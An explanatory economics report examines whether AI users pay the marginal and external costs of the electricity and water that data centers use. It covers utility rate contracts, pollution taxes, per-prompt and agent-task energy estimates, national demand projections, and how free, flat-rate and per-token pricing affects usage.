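# Do AI users pay for the energy and water they use? Marginal cost, external cost and the dispute over public concern

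## What it means to pay the marginal cost

Artificial intelligence (AI) services such as chatbots run in data centers, large buildings full of computers that use electricity day and night. Many data centers also evaporate water for cooling, and many of the power plants that supply them use water too. As companies build more data centers, people in many countries have begun to argue over who pays for the electricity and water. Most of the evidence and the most intense debate come from the United States.

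The industry answers that data centers buy electricity like any other large customer. The pro-industry brochure *Power Has to Come from Somewhere* (2026) says, "They don't set rates. They pay them." *Five Concerns About AI Data Centers, and What to Do About Them* (2026), a report from the think tank ITIF, also rejects the claim that data center growth must raise household bills.

Critics reply that other people bear part of the cost. The economist Willem Thorbecke, in *AI Data Centers and Electricity Demand*, argues that the big technology companies bargain hard for cheap power, shift electricity costs to other customers and meet part of their demand by burning coal and other fossil fuels. Some writers agree partly with each side. Slow Boring's *Should data centers pay a carbon tax?*, a post in a policy newsletter, calls most of the alarm about water and power prices overblown, but treats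 carbon dioxide as a serious complaint because it harms people worldwide.

Both camps can be right about the facts they cite, because a company can pay every bill in full and the bills can still leave out part of what its use costs. On March 4, 2026, seven leading technology companies accepted a pledge that they "must pay for the full cost of the energy and infrastructure" that data centers need (White House, *Ratepayer Protection Pledge Proclamation*, 2026). The proclamation contains nothing about pollution or water. By late October, data centers were paying for the electricity they consumed and generally for their connection to the grid, but the rules were less clear for new power plants and wider grid upgrades (Harder, *Who pays for the AI power boom?*, 2026). Whether this amounts to paying the full cost depends on which cost is meant. Economists mean a particular cost, and measuring it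 requires a few units.

### Power and energy

A kilowatt is a unit of power, the rate at which a device uses electricity. A kilowatt-hour is a unit of energy, the amount a one-kilowatt device uses in an hour. *Do Two Electricity Pricing Wrongs Make a Right?* (Borenstein and Bushnell, 2021) estimates that one kilowatt-hour runs a microwave oven for an hour or a central air conditioner for 10 to 15 minutes. It puts the average American household's use at about 900 kilowatt-hours a month, equivalent to a steady draw of about 1.25 kilowatts.

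Households pay for electricity by the kilowatt-hour. Power plants and utilities trade it in megawatt-hours, each 1,000 kilowatt-hours, so a wholesale price of $40 per megawatt-hour is 4 cents per kilowatt-hour. A gigawatt, or 1,000 megawatts, is about the output of a conventional nuclear reactor, according to *AI's Energy Footprint Warrants Markets, Not Panic*, an analysis by the think tank R Street. A data center that draws 500 megawatts around the clock therefore uses half the output of such a reactor, which is the same amount of electricity that 400,000 average households use.

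Fuel costs depend on how much energy people use, measured in kilowatt-hours, while the cost of plants and lines depends on the most power they draw at once, measured in kilowatts. Utilities build for that peak, so on most days, R Street notes, the system needs less than half of its infrastructure and capacity. An extra megawatt-hour may take only a little more fuel on a mild spring night but may be more than the system can deliver in a heat wave.

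### Marginal cost and the efficient price

Marginal cost is the cost of supplying one more unit, and it depends on how much time the supplier has to adjust. Short-run marginal cost applies while equipment is fixed. For electricity, it is mostly the cost of fuel as long as some plant has spare capacity. Once every available plant is at full capacity, one user can get another megawatt-hour only if someone else goes without it, and the marginal cost is what it was worth to the user who lost it. Long-run marginal cost applies when suppliers have time to build, and it includes the cost of new plants and lines.

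A simple model by Crampes and Estache (2026), in *On the predictability of the effects of data centers electricity demand shocks*, connects the two. Let *c* be the operating cost of a unit of electricity and *r* the cost of the capacity needed to produce it. If the system has exactly as much capacity as its users are willing to pay for, the efficient price is

*p* = *c* + *r*.

Power plants take time to build, so when a large data center arrives, the price has to rise above *c* + *r* until some existing users cut back. Those users lose in the short run. Crampes and Estache find that they recover later only if the data center finances its own capacity needs and does not have too much bargaining power.

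The White House pledge suggests that buyers should pay long-run marginal cost, since it commits companies to secure the new generation they need and to pay for the grid upgrades that serve them. In *The Economics of Fixed Cost Recovery by Utilities*, Severin Borenstein (2016) argues for short-run marginal cost. He says that in a shortage the efficient price is the scarcity value of electricity at that moment, regardless of what a new plant would cost. He accepts long-run cost as a rough guide to financing expansion. In Crampes and Estache's model, the two costs are equal when capacity is at its optimal level and differ when demand grows faster than capacity can be built, which is why the choice matters so much for AI now.

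The price also has to include harm to people outside the deal. Suppose a buyer values one unit of a service at 12. Supplying it costs the supplier 10, and smoke from the power plant causes harm worth 5 to the neighbors. At any price between 10 and 12, the buyer and supplier both gain, by a total of 2. But the neighbors lose 5, so society is worse off by 3, even though the supplier covered its costs and the buyer paid the asking price.

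The harm of 5 is an external cost, meaning that it falls on people outside the transaction and is missing from the price. Adding it to the supplier's marginal cost of 10 gives the social marginal cost, 15. If the price were 15, the buyer who values the unit at 12 would decline, and society would avoid the loss of 3 (a deadweight loss). A buyer who values the unit at 20 would still buy it, and should, because the benefit exceeds the supplier's cost and the harm combined. The case for a price equal to social marginal cost is that people then buy only the units that are worth more to them than they cost society.

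So the efficient amount of pollution is rarely zero. A Slow Boring post imagines a machine that would protect every American from cancer but need 100 million megawatt-hours of new electricity. The post argues that the country should obviously run it, even though emissions would rise. This doesn't establish whether a given use of AI is worth its cost, but if the price includes the harm from pollution, the person paying can make that judgment.

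A price can also be too high. In one of Borenstein's illustrations, the social marginal cost of electricity is 12 cents per kilowatt-hour. At a price of 8 cents, people leave on lights that are not worth the cost. At 22 cents, some people decide against an electric car they would have bought if electricity were priced at 12 cents. So charging data centers as much as possible is a different policy from charging them what their use costs.

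### External costs, pecuniary externalities and cost shifts

Complaints about data centers tend to run together three burdens on other people, and the differences matter because each has its own remedy.

When a data center draws more power and a gas-fired plant burns more gas to supply it, people breathe the exhaust or live with a warmer climate without compensation. This damage is an external cost. Buyers use too much electricity if the price leaves this cost out.

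Market prices reflect the scarcity of things that somebody owns and sells, such as wood or the copper and gold in computer chips, but nobody sells clean air. Mises Wire's *The Environmental Costs of AI are Overblown* argues that markets cope with scarcity through prices. As wood ran short in England, its price rose tenfold between 1540 and 1620, and people turned to coal. On pollution, the article switches to arguing that human flourishing should rank above leaving nature untouched. That may well be a reason to accept some harm, but it doesn't justify leaving the harm out of the price.

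A pecuniary externality is an effect on others that works only through market prices. When a data center adds to demand on a hot evening, grid operators have to call on more expensive plants, and the wholesale price rises for every buyer in the area. Households and factories pay more, but the owners of the power plants receive more, and to that extent the money is transferred rather than wasted. *Data Centers and Electricity Bills* (Lee and Schmalz, 2026) sets out the standard result that, in a complete market without frictions, such price changes do not reduce efficiency. They can reduce it when households are unable to borrow or to move away cheaply. A family with a higher bill still suffers a real loss, but a tax designed for pollution would be the wrong remedy, because a higher price in a shortage gives people a reason to save power and investors a reason to build.

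A cost shift is a cost that one customer causes and that a utility recovers from others through regulated rates. Cost shifts can happen because of how American utilities set prices. In most places a single company owns the local wires, and a state commission approves its rates. The usual method is average-cost pricing, which divides the utility's total approved costs by its sales. The costs are pooled, then split among customers by formula or negotiation.

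A utility that wins a data center by offering it a special contract at less than the cost of serving it can recover the difference from its other customers. Researchers at Harvard found dozens of contracts negotiated outside the normal process for setting rates, according to the Salata Institute's *How you subsidize big tech with your electricity bill*. The public often cannot see the terms, so it is hard for outsiders to tell whether each contract contains a subsidy. The fuller report, Harvard ELI's *Extracting Profits from the Public* (2025), draws on nearly 50 regulatory proceedings and casts doubt on utilities' claims that they keep data center costs off other people's bills. It also describes how technology companies have pressured regulators by repeatedly telling them that unfavorable rates could send the investment elsewhere.

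A subsidy of this kind, unlike a pure price effect, distorts what the data center does. Craig Pirrong argues in *The Answer to the Data Center Wars is "Get the Prices Right"* (2026) that a developer that pays less than the full cost of grid power will take too much from the grid and build too little generation of its own.

A large customer that pays more than its own marginal cost can also benefit other customers, because it helps to cover the utility's large fixed costs. NRDC, an environmental group, argues in *AI Should Pull Its Own (Electric) Weight* that other customers' bills could stabilize or fall if data centers pay for their power and for a share of the common grid and of policy costs. The right share is hard to work out. A line that a utility builds for one data center may serve a whole town ten years later, and there is no single correct way to split its cost. Ted Kury (2026),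 in *It may be almost impossible to make data centers pay*, warns that it is unclear how anyone will calculate the cost of the energy that data centers use, and that the full effect on prices may take years to appear.

The AI companies' promises fit these categories quite well. In *Covering electricity price increases*, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, says data centers can raise other people's bills by requiring costly grid upgrades, which are a possible cost shift, and by tightening the power market, which is a pecuniary externality. The company promises to cover both. It also makes a general commitment to address environmental impacts, with water-efficient cooling as the example, but doesn't offer to pay for harm. The White House pledge follows the same pattern. Both documents address bills, which by definition don't include external costs.

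### Pigou's tax and Coase's bargain

The classic remedy for external costs is a Pigouvian tax, named after Arthur Pigou, the English economist who analyzed them in 1920. The tax equals the external cost of one more unit, which is 5 in the example. The supplier would then have to recover 15, so it could still sell to the buyer who values the unit at 20 but not to the one who values it at 12. The government needs no information about the buyers, but it does need to know the harm, and estimates of that vary a lot. Borenstein answers that any policy that makes somebody spend money on reducing pollution puts a value on the harm, openly or not. Slow Boring proposes a tax of this type for data centers alone, set at the worldwide damage from their carbon emissions. Borenstein and Bushnell observe that governments have used subsidies for clean energy and efficiency programs more often than a price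 on the damage.

Ronald Coase objected in 1960 that a tax is not always necessary, because the people involved can sometimes reach the same result by bargaining. In the earlier example, the sale does 5 of harm to the neighbors and gains the buyer and supplier 2 between them. If the neighbors have a legal right to clean air, the buyer and supplier must offer them at least 5 for permission, which is more than they would gain. If the supplier has the right to pollute, the neighbors can offer 3 to stop the sale, which is more than the buyer and supplier would gain from it and less than the neighbors would lose. The sale does not happen in either case, and the legal rule determines only who would have to pay whom.

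The argument depends on clear rights and low bargaining costs. A contract between a data center and a utility comes close to meeting both conditions, since there are only two parties, professionals negotiate the terms, and a meter records the electricity used. *Is AI Really to Blame for Costly Electricity Bills?*, a post on the economics blog Knowledge Problem, builds on this by arguing that a data center can "pay for its own power" without owning a power plant, as long as its contract makes it fund the future costs that its demand causes. Households take no part in these negotiations, however, so the data center and the utility could both benefit at households' expense, a risk that the secret contracts highlight. The post proposes keeping such contracts under regulatory oversight, so protecting households depends largely on how well regulators do their job.

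Bargaining over climate damage is hopeless because it affects billions of people, many of them not yet born. A tax, or a rule that works like one, is a more realistic remedy.

### The chain of payments

Several companies, each with its own contract, stand between a person who types a question into a chatbot and the power plant that supplies the electricity. Whether AI users pay for the resources they use depends on the payments under all of these contracts.

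| Who pays whom | What sets the price | How it can miss the cost of one more unit |
|---|---|---|
| User to AI company | A subscription, a charge per use, or nothing | One more question may cost the user nothing |
| AI company to data center owner | A lease, or internal accounts if the owner is the same company | A fixed rent does not vary with the cost of power at that hour |
| Data center owner to utility or power market | A regulated rate, a special contract or a market price | The rate may reflect average cost, or a discount |
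| Utility to power plants | A wholesale market, or the utility's own costs | The price may omit all or part of the harm from pollution |
| Data center owner to water supplier | Usually a rate that a public body sets or approves | The rate may not rise when water is scarce |
| Anyone to the people whom pollution harms | Usually nothing | There is no price |

These prices are wrong for unrelated reasons. Pirrong says he knows little about the technology, but he thinks the price of water is almost certainly wrong because working markets for water hardly exist. When an AI company leases capacity from a data center owner, the problem is who takes responsibility. Anthropic makes its promises directly for data centers it develops with partners, but for capacity it leases in existing ones, it is still "exploring further ways" to deal with the effect on prices. In some places, the wrong price is deliberate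 policy. Crampes and Estache cite an industry estimate that data centers in many Southeast Asian countries pay an average of 7 percent less for grid power than a typical industrial user, because governments want to attract them.

Errors in an electricity rate can offset one another. Including a share of the utility's fixed costs makes the rate too high for efficiency, while leaving out the cost of pollution makes it too low. Borenstein and Bushnell found that in most of the country, American households in 2014 to 2016 paid more than the social marginal cost of their electricity, which includes pollution. Data centers buy power on different terms, so the finding does not carry over to them, but it shows that unpriced pollution does not by itself mean the price is too low.

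Correcting the price at one stage between the power plant and the user does not correct it at the next. A tax on a power plant's emissions would raise the data center's electricity bill, and perhaps the rent the AI company pays. But a user with a flat monthly subscription would still pay nothing extra for one more question. The tax would instead affect what hardware the companies buy, where they build and how much free use they give away.

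## How much electricity and water one use of AI takes

In August 2025 Google published the first detailed measurement of how much electricity and water a large AI service uses in everyday operation. A typical text prompt to its Gemini assistant took 0.24 watt-hours of electricity (a watt-hour is a thousandth of a kilowatt-hour) and 0.26 milliliters of water, about five drops. People now also give AI tasks that run for minutes or hours, and one of these can take several hundred times as much electricity as a short exchange with a chatbot.

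### A chat prompt

*Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that Gemini used 0.24 watt-hours per prompt in May 2025, calculated by metering the machines that served it and dividing their energy use by the number of prompts. The AI chips used 0.14 watt-hours, the processors and memory around them used 0.06, idle reserve machines used 0.02, and cooling and other building overhead used 0.02. The total excludes training, networks outside the data center and the user's own phone or laptop. Many earlier studies counted only the energy used by busy chips, a method that would have given Google a figure of 0.10 watt-hours.

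To calculate Google's unusual "median", the researchers ranked its models by average energy per prompt, found the model that served the middle prompt, and reported that model's average. Rare prompts that use a lot of energy barely affect this number, but all of their energy still counts toward the total that power plants must supply.

The average electricity use per prompt can be well above the median. In *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling*, a Microsoft team (Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues, 2025) simulated large open models on busy servers and estimated a median of 0.31 watt-hours per query. They also calculated that a billion such queries a day would need 0.7 gigawatt-hours, or an average of 0.7 watt-hours each. The average is higher because long answers raise it and because the team adds 31 percent for uneven demand over the day, spare machines and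 networking.

Other estimates of the electricity used by a typical prompt are close to Google's. The research group Epoch AI put an ordinary ChatGPT query at about 0.3 watt-hours in 2025, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave 0.34 without explaining how he got it. In *TokWatt*, a database of 134 published estimates, Bahi (2026) found that five independent figures for ordinary commercial chat were all between 0.24 and 0.42 watt-hours.

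An older figure, 3 watt-hours or "ten times a Google search", still circulates. *From myth to metrics*, an article on the OECD's AI site, traces it to a 2023 interview in which the chairman of Google's parent company said that an exchange with a language model probably cost ten times as much as a keyword search. He may not have been talking about electricity, but a researcher then multiplied Google's 2009 figure for a search, 0.3 watt-hours, by ten.

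*What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky 2026), a newer guide from Epoch AI, gives 0.6 watt-hours for a 100-word prompt to a free chatbot. This is consistent with the earlier figure of 0.3 watt-hours, because the new one includes a share of the energy used to develop the model. All of these figures go out of date quickly. Google reported that the energy used by its median prompt fell by a factor of 33 in the year to May 2025.

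The water figure is narrower than the electricity figure because it covers only water that evaporates at the data center. Google multiplied the prompt's energy, minus the building overhead, by its average of 1.15 liters per kilowatt-hour. Power plants evaporate water too, and each liter they use per kilowatt-hour would add 0.24 milliliters to the prompt's total. If they use about as much per kilowatt-hour as Google's cooling systems, the total would roughly double. The French company Mistral reported 45 milliliters for one chatbot response, but that number comes from a life-cycle assessment, which covers much more than cooling.

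### Reasoning, images and video

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A reasoning model writes out its working at length before it answers, often hidden from the user. Because a model produces its output one token at a time, the energy it uses rises roughly in line with the length of the output. When Oviedo and colleagues raised the median output from 300 tokens to 5,000, the median energy rose 13-fold, to 3.91 watt-hours. Bahi's value for a reasoning answer is 4.7 watt-hours, but nine of the ten estimates behind it come from a single modeling study, so the agreement between the two figures is only weak evidence that they are right.

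Bahi estimates that generating one image takes 1.2 watt-hours and generating a short video clip takes 124. The video figure is little more than a guess at the order of magnitude, because the estimates behind it range from 4.3 to 944 watt-hours and all describe open models at modest resolutions. No company has published a measurement for a leading commercial video model.

### Tasks for agents

An agent is a language model that works through a task in steps. It might write code, run it, read the error message and try again, without further instruction from the user. In *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use*, a white paper from the carbon-accounting company Watershed, Bistline and colleagues (2026) write that one request to an agent can set off from 5 to more than 50 separate calls to the model. At each call the model goes back over everything that has happened so far, so the amount of text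 it processes grows rapidly.

The most detailed public account is The Climate Brink's *The real energy use of agentic AI*, in which the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather analyzed eight weeks of his own logs from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. His 1,138 prompts led to more than 14,000 model calls and 3.2 billion tokens. Of those tokens, 96 percent were old text that the model was re-reading, and about 0.4 percent were output that he saw. He estimates that the work used 170 kilowatt-hours, or about 150 watt-hours per prompt, roughly 600 times as much as a chat prompt uses.

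Couch (2026), in *Electricity use of AI coding agents*, made a similar calculation and got 41 watt-hours for a median session, compared with Hausfather's 600. Most of that gap comes from the amount of work involved, since Couch's median session took 24 model calls and about 600,000 tokens, while Hausfather's took more than a hundred calls and around ten million tokens.

Couch and Hausfather know exactly how many tokens they used but have little idea how much energy each token took. Anthropic publishes no figure. Couch took Epoch AI's estimate for an older OpenAI model and split it between input and output in proportion to Anthropic's prices, an assumption he calls "pretty silly". Hausfather applied three published methods to his token count and got between 70 and 330 kilowatt-hours. But one of the methods is Couch's and another also infers energy from prices, so the three are not really independent.

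Some evidence suggests that prices are a poor guide to energy use. In *Scaling Shapley Energy Attribution to Large LLM Batches*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much energy each request in a group was responsible for and compared the results with a rule that weights tokens by the usual price ratio. For requests from an agent service, the rule's errors added up to 99 percent of the energy being divided. It assigned too much energy to requests with a lot of input, and nearly all of an agent's tokens are input. The price-based figures for agents could therefore be too high, although Couch and Hausfather both give much less weight to re-read text, which the rule did not.

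Researchers are only beginning to measure agents' electricity use directly. *Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026) measured the power drawn by a coding agent that ran a mid-sized open model on one task at a time. The graphics processors, the chips that do most of the computation in AI, drew 56 percent of the system's power, so measuring them alone would have missed the other 44 percent.

The table gives Bahi's central values. They cover the server and the building's overhead, but leave out idle machines and training.

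| Use | Watt-hours (range) | Evidence | Electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short chat answer | 0.34 (0.16–0.99) | Seven estimates, including Google's measurement | 0.003 cents |
| One image | 1.2 (0.63–13) | Three estimates | 0.01 cents |
| Reasoning answer | 4.7 (1.1–34) | Ten estimates, nine from one study | 0.05 cents |
| Short video clip | 124 (4.3–944) | Three estimates for open models | 1.2 cents |
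| One task for a coding agent | 150 (60–290) | One user's logs | 1.5 cents |
| A developer's day with coding agents | 2,150 (1,200–5,900) | Two users' logs | 22 cents |

Nobody has published a measurement of how much water agent tasks use. At Google's average rate of water use per watt-hour, a task that uses 150 watt-hours would evaporate about 160 milliliters of water at the data center, or about two-thirds of a cup.

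### What the electricity costs

At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, a prompt that takes 0.3 watt-hours uses 0.003 cents' worth of electricity. Ten such prompts a day use about 1.1 kilowatt-hours a year, which costs about 11 cents. An average American household uses that much electricity in less than an hour.

Hausfather's AI use averages 3 kilowatt-hours a day, worth 30 cents. At that rate he would use about 1,100 kilowatt-hours a year, worth $110, though the uncertainty about energy per token means the true figure could be anywhere from about $40 to $220. His yearly total is a thousand times that of the person who sends ten chat prompts a day, and about a tenth of what a household uses. These sums would nearly double at household rates, which averaged 18.31 cents per kilowatt-hour in July 2026, according to preliminary federal data in EconoTimes' *MIT Paper Estimates Data Centers Raised U.S.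 Residential Power Rates 2.1%* (2026). At that price, a year's electricity would cost 20 cents for the chat user and about $200 for Hausfather.

Even for heavy users, electricity is a small part of what the service costs. On a median working day, Couch's AI use took 1.3 kilowatt-hours of electricity, worth 13 cents, while the tokens would have cost $15 to $20 at Anthropic's list prices. These sums leave out the harm from pollution.

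### One more prompt, or a lasting rise in use

All of these figures are averages, calculated by dividing the measured or estimated energy use of a set of machines by the amount of work they did. Marginal cost depends on the energy that one more prompt adds, which can be far less than the average.

AI servers handle many requests together. To produce each token, the chip reads the whole model from its memory, and it does this once for all the requests it is serving at that moment. Luo and colleagues measured one such step for a small open model on an Nvidia H100, a common AI chip. The step used 2.66 joules with one request and 9.15 joules with 256 (a watt-hour is 3,600 joules). Energy rose almost in a straight line between the two, so each extra request added about 0.025 joules.

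With eight requests on the chip, the average is about 0.36 joules per request, and a ninth request adds only 7 percent of that. The average drops to 0.036 joules at 256 requests, where one more adds about 70 percent of the average. Marginal energy is therefore furthest below the average when a server is lightly loaded. In the real traffic logs that Luo and colleagues replayed, the conversation and agent services averaged only 7 to 10 requests per step at their recorded rates.

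Sharing also explains why laboratory tests used to give high figures. Testers often ran one request at a time, and Oviedo and colleagues find that this overstated the energy of a query by a factor of 4 to 20. *Understanding Efficiency* (2026) reports a larger effect, a drop from 0.12 to 0.0011 watt-hours per request after the researchers used less precise arithmetic and better serving software and spaced the requests evenly.

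Researchers disagree about whether to count idle power, which a chip draws even when it has nothing to do. *JouleShare* (2026) subtracts it because it doesn't depend on which requests run. Google counts it, and includes its reserve machines as well. When the set of servers is fixed, another prompt doesn't change the idle power, so JouleShare's method is closer to short-run marginal cost. Counting idle power makes more sense over the longer run, because companies buy enough servers to handle their busiest hours. If use at those hours rises for good, they have to install more machines, each of which adds idle power, cooling and demand on the grid.

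This idle time could account for a large part of the total. In Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026) assume that servers answering users' requests will run at an average of 20 percent of their computing capability in 2030, and that an idle AI server draws 20 percent of its rated power. By their formula, such a server would use at least 44 percent of its electricity while idle. Google attributes only 10 percent of its prompt's energy to idle machines. The definitions differ, and Google may keep its machines busier than most companies do, but reliable data on this are scarce.

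The long-run view matters more in judging whether AI users pay for what they use. Serving one more prompt at 3 a.m. costs almost nothing, but when a hundred million people take up a new habit, someone has to build data centers and power plants. An average that includes idle machines is a reasonable estimate of the energy that growth requires, though an imperfect one, since new chips are usually more efficient than those already running.

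### How to count training

Before anyone can use a model, its developer has to train it. Ostrovsky estimates that the final training run for Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, took as much energy as a town of 4,000 Americans uses in a year. At the three companies with data, final runs made up less than a quarter of spending on computing for research and development. The rest went to experiments, failed attempts and models that the companies never released.

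Training is a fixed cost. Another prompt adds nothing to the energy already used to train the model, so the short-run marginal cost of a prompt excludes training. Bistline and colleagues treat a trained model as a large investment, like a factory, and spread the emissions from training over the output the model produces in its working life. In their example of a company that spends $100,000 a year on AI, training accounts for between 32 and 56 percent of the footprint, depending on how many tokens the model processes before its developer retires it, a number that no leading developer discloses.

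Each prompt's share of the training energy depends heavily on how many prompts the model answers. In an invented example, training uses 100 gigawatt-hours and the model answers a trillion prompts, so each prompt's share is 0.1 watt-hours. If users move to a rival and the model answers only half as many prompts, the share doubles, although training used no more electricity. Bistline and colleagues recommend reporting training separately until the industry agrees on a method.

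Estimates should still include some of the electricity and water used for training. Companies train models because they expect people to use them, and they are willing to spend more on training when they expect more use. A lasting rise in demand therefore leads to more training, even though no single prompt does. The increase is probably smaller than the average share suggests, because a model can serve twice as many users without a second training run. The long-run marginal figure for training is then somewhere between zero and the average, and nobody has estimated where.

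### National totals

Nobody outside the AI companies knows how many tasks of each kind people give to AI, so researchers can't calculate a national total by adding up prompts. But Bahi's examples show which kinds of use could matter. A billion short chat answers a day would draw about 14 megawatts, a tiny load for a power grid. If a billion people each sent 20 chat prompts and gave agents ten tasks every day, their use would draw about 63 gigawatts, nearly as much as the expected average for all the world's data centers in 2026.

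Smith and colleagues instead start with sales data and forecasts for servers and AI chips. They estimate how much electricity each type uses in a year, then add storage, networking and cooling. By this method, American data centers used 192 terawatt-hours (192 billion kilowatt-hours) in 2024, or 4.7 percent of the country's electricity. Growth of 22 percent in 2025 and 29 percent in 2026 would bring that to about 300 terawatt-hours.

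Their central projection for 2030 is 649 terawatt-hours, or 11.8 percent of national use, with a range from 9.5 to 15.3 percent. The ends of the range combine the highest or the lowest value of every uncertain assumption, so they are extreme cases rather than likely outcomes. The most influential assumption is how busy the servers that answer users' requests are and how much power they draw when idle. If both are higher than expected, the 2030 figure rises by more than 20 percent with the same equipment. For lack of better data, the researchers also assume that all of the world's custom-made AI chips are in the United States, which probably raises the projection.

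Data centers also run streaming, online storage and business software, so AI accounts for only part of these totals. Bahi cites a forecast by the research firm Gartner that AI servers will use 31 percent of the world's data center electricity in 2026. The Berkeley projection for the United States puts their share at 55 percent in 2030, excluding cooling, or about 6.5 percent of all American electricity.

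The economist John Quiggin (2026), in *AI Electricity use*, estimates a much lower figure from OpenAI's spending. OpenAI spent about $8 billion in 2025 on running its services for users. If a quarter of that paid for electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the company used 20 terawatt-hours, or about 0.5 percent of American demand. Quiggin doubles this to cover the rest of the industry, which gives 1 percent in 2025. He expects growth of 15 percent a year to raise the share to 2 percent by 2030. The one-quarter share for electricity is his own assumption, and the estimates rise or fall in proportion to it.

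Quiggin leaves out training because he regards it as a bet on future growth, not a cost of serving today's users. That explains only a little of his difference with Berkeley. Smith and colleagues expect training to take about a fifth of AI servers' power in 2030, so without it their 6.5 percent would still be above 5 percent. Their figure also covers AI other than chatbots and image generators, but most of the remaining gap comes from how much AI use each expects. Smith and colleagues count the chips that manufacturers expect to sell. Quiggin doubts that customers will ever pay enough to keep so many chips in use, and he thinks AI agents make too many errors to change that.

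Revenue growth so far supports the higher forecast. Ostrovsky reports that each year the fastest-growing AI company has multiplied its revenue about tenfold and data centers' power needs have roughly doubled. Neither can keep growing that fast for long, but Quiggin's forecast of 15 percent a year already looks too low.

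## What users pay AI companies for each use

Some users pay AI companies nothing, subscribers pay a fixed monthly fee, and other customers pay for every token. For free users and subscribers, one more prompt costs nothing until they reach a usage limit, however much computing it takes.

### Free, flat-rate and per-token prices

OpenAI removed the daily limit on text chats in the free version of ChatGPT in August 2026, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI removes the daily limit on free ChatGPT chats*. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Free Tier FAQ*, free users can send unlimited everyday text messages. It also lists separate limits on creating images, uploading files and analyzing data. Free users get GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest model in its family.

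Subscribers get stronger models and higher limits. OpenAI's Pro plan costs $100 or $200 a month. The $100 version includes up to 15 hours a day of conversation with OpenAI's main voice model, and the $200 version includes unlimited conversation. Anthropic sets both a five-hour limit and a weekly limit. Its Max plan allows five times as much use as its Pro plan, and its Ultra plan allows ten times as much per week.

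Software developers usually pay per token, and so do a growing number of businesses. In some contracts with large organizations, OpenAI has replaced a per-message charge with separate prices for input and output tokens. Longer reasoning uses more tokens at the same price per token, so it costs the user more.

The table lists prices from OpenAI's rate card and from Anthropic's *Pricing* and *Claude Fable 5.2*. The last column shows what a short chat prompt with 1,000 tokens of input and 300 of output would cost at those prices.

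| Model | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | One short chat prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $0.20 | $1.20 | 0.06 cents |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | $2 | $10 | 0.5 cents |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2 | $10 | 0.5 cents |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 | $20 | 1 cent |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 | $40 | 2 cents |
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 | $50 | 2.5 cents |

Agents cost far more to use. The average coding-agent prompt in Zeke Hausfather's logs used about 2.8 million tokens, nearly all of them re-read text. Anthropic charges 20 cents per million tokens for re-read text on Fable 5.2, but the whole prompt would still cost about $1.80. Subscribers within their plan's usage limits pay nothing extra for it.

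That gap has pushed companies toward metering. When Anthropic announced weekly limits in July 2025, it said some customers were running its coding agent around the clock and that "one user consumed tens of thousands in model usage on a $200 plan" (quoted in Willison, 2025). In 2026, it let subscribers spend up to half of their weekly allowance on Fable 5, then its strongest generally available model, at no extra cost for a few weeks. When that offer ended in July, Pro subscribers had to pay per token for the model. Max subscribers kept access, but their overall limits fell by a third as a temporary bonus expired, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic slashes Claude Fable 5 limits in Max and Team Premium*. The same rules now apply to Fable 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable models on your plan*. Google has also added credits that subscribers can use in its coding tool when they need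 more than their plan includes.

Even when an AI company charges per token, the person who decides whether to send a prompt may not pay for it. An employee whose company gets the bill pays nothing, like a free user. Many employers can set a budget to limit this use, since both OpenAI and Anthropic offer spending controls on their business plans.

### What goes wrong when one more use is free

Suppose a subscriber has five tasks for a coding agent, and each costs the AI company $1 to run. The tasks are worth $20, $5, $2, 60 cents and 20 cents to her. If her subscription has no charge per task, she runs all five, because each is worth something to her. The last two cost the company $2 but are worth only 80 cents to her, so $1.20 is lost. If she had to pay $1 per task, she would run only the first three.

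Even if the company's monthly fee covers the cost of all five tasks and leaves a profit, she pays the same whether she runs three or five, so she has no reason to skip the last two.

Zhang and Long (2026) apply the same reasoning to the choice of model in their draft paper, *The Electricity Cost of Everyday AI*. The best model for society is the one with the highest quality after subtracting the user's time, the delay, the money cost and the harm from the energy used. A subscriber leaves out the harm, and often the money cost too. If she can't tell whether a small model would be good enough, she can choose the strongest one to reduce the risk of a bad answer at no extra charge.

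A task can't waste more than it costs to run, so ordinary chat can waste little. At the list price of GPT-5.6 Luna, 20 short prompts a day would cost about $4 a year. Even if they were all worthless to the user, free access would waste roughly that much at most, apart from harm to other people. An agent task that costs $1 can waste more than a thousand of those prompts could, so flat-rate access to agents matters much more than free chat.

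### Limits, waiting and smaller models

Companies can also discourage low-value use by setting usage limits. Users who expect to reach a limit have a reason to skip less valuable prompts, because each one uses up allowance they may want later. In the example, a subscriber with room for only three tasks would choose the three most valuable, just as she would at a price of $1.

But Anthropic estimated in 2025 that its weekly limits would apply to less than 5 percent of subscribers. The rest could still send another prompt at no extra charge unless they had reached the five-hour limit.

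The unit in which a limit is measured also matters. For some time, subscribers to two of OpenAI's plans could send GPT-5.5 up to 160 messages every three hours, so a one-line question used as much of the allowance as a long document. Anthropic's limits depend on the model, the length of the chat and the size of any files, which brings them closer to the cost of computing. Similarly, the faster modes of OpenAI's coding agent use up a subscriber's allowance 2.5 or 8 times as quickly as the standard mode.

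Usage limits are worse than prices at directing AI use to the people for whom it is most valuable. One subscriber may hit the limit during urgent work while another leaves most of an allowance unused. Many plans now sell extra use at the per-token price, which lets the first subscriber continue. On these plans, one more prompt is free up to the limit and costs the full list price beyond it.

Slower service is another way to ration computing. Anthropic gives Max and Ultra subscribers priority when traffic is high, so free users and Pro subscribers are more likely to wait. Waiting discourages people who don't much need an answer, but the time they lose doesn't become revenue for the company, as a payment would. Anthropic also sells a fast mode for Fable 5.2, which produces text up to 2.5 times as quickly for twice the price per token.

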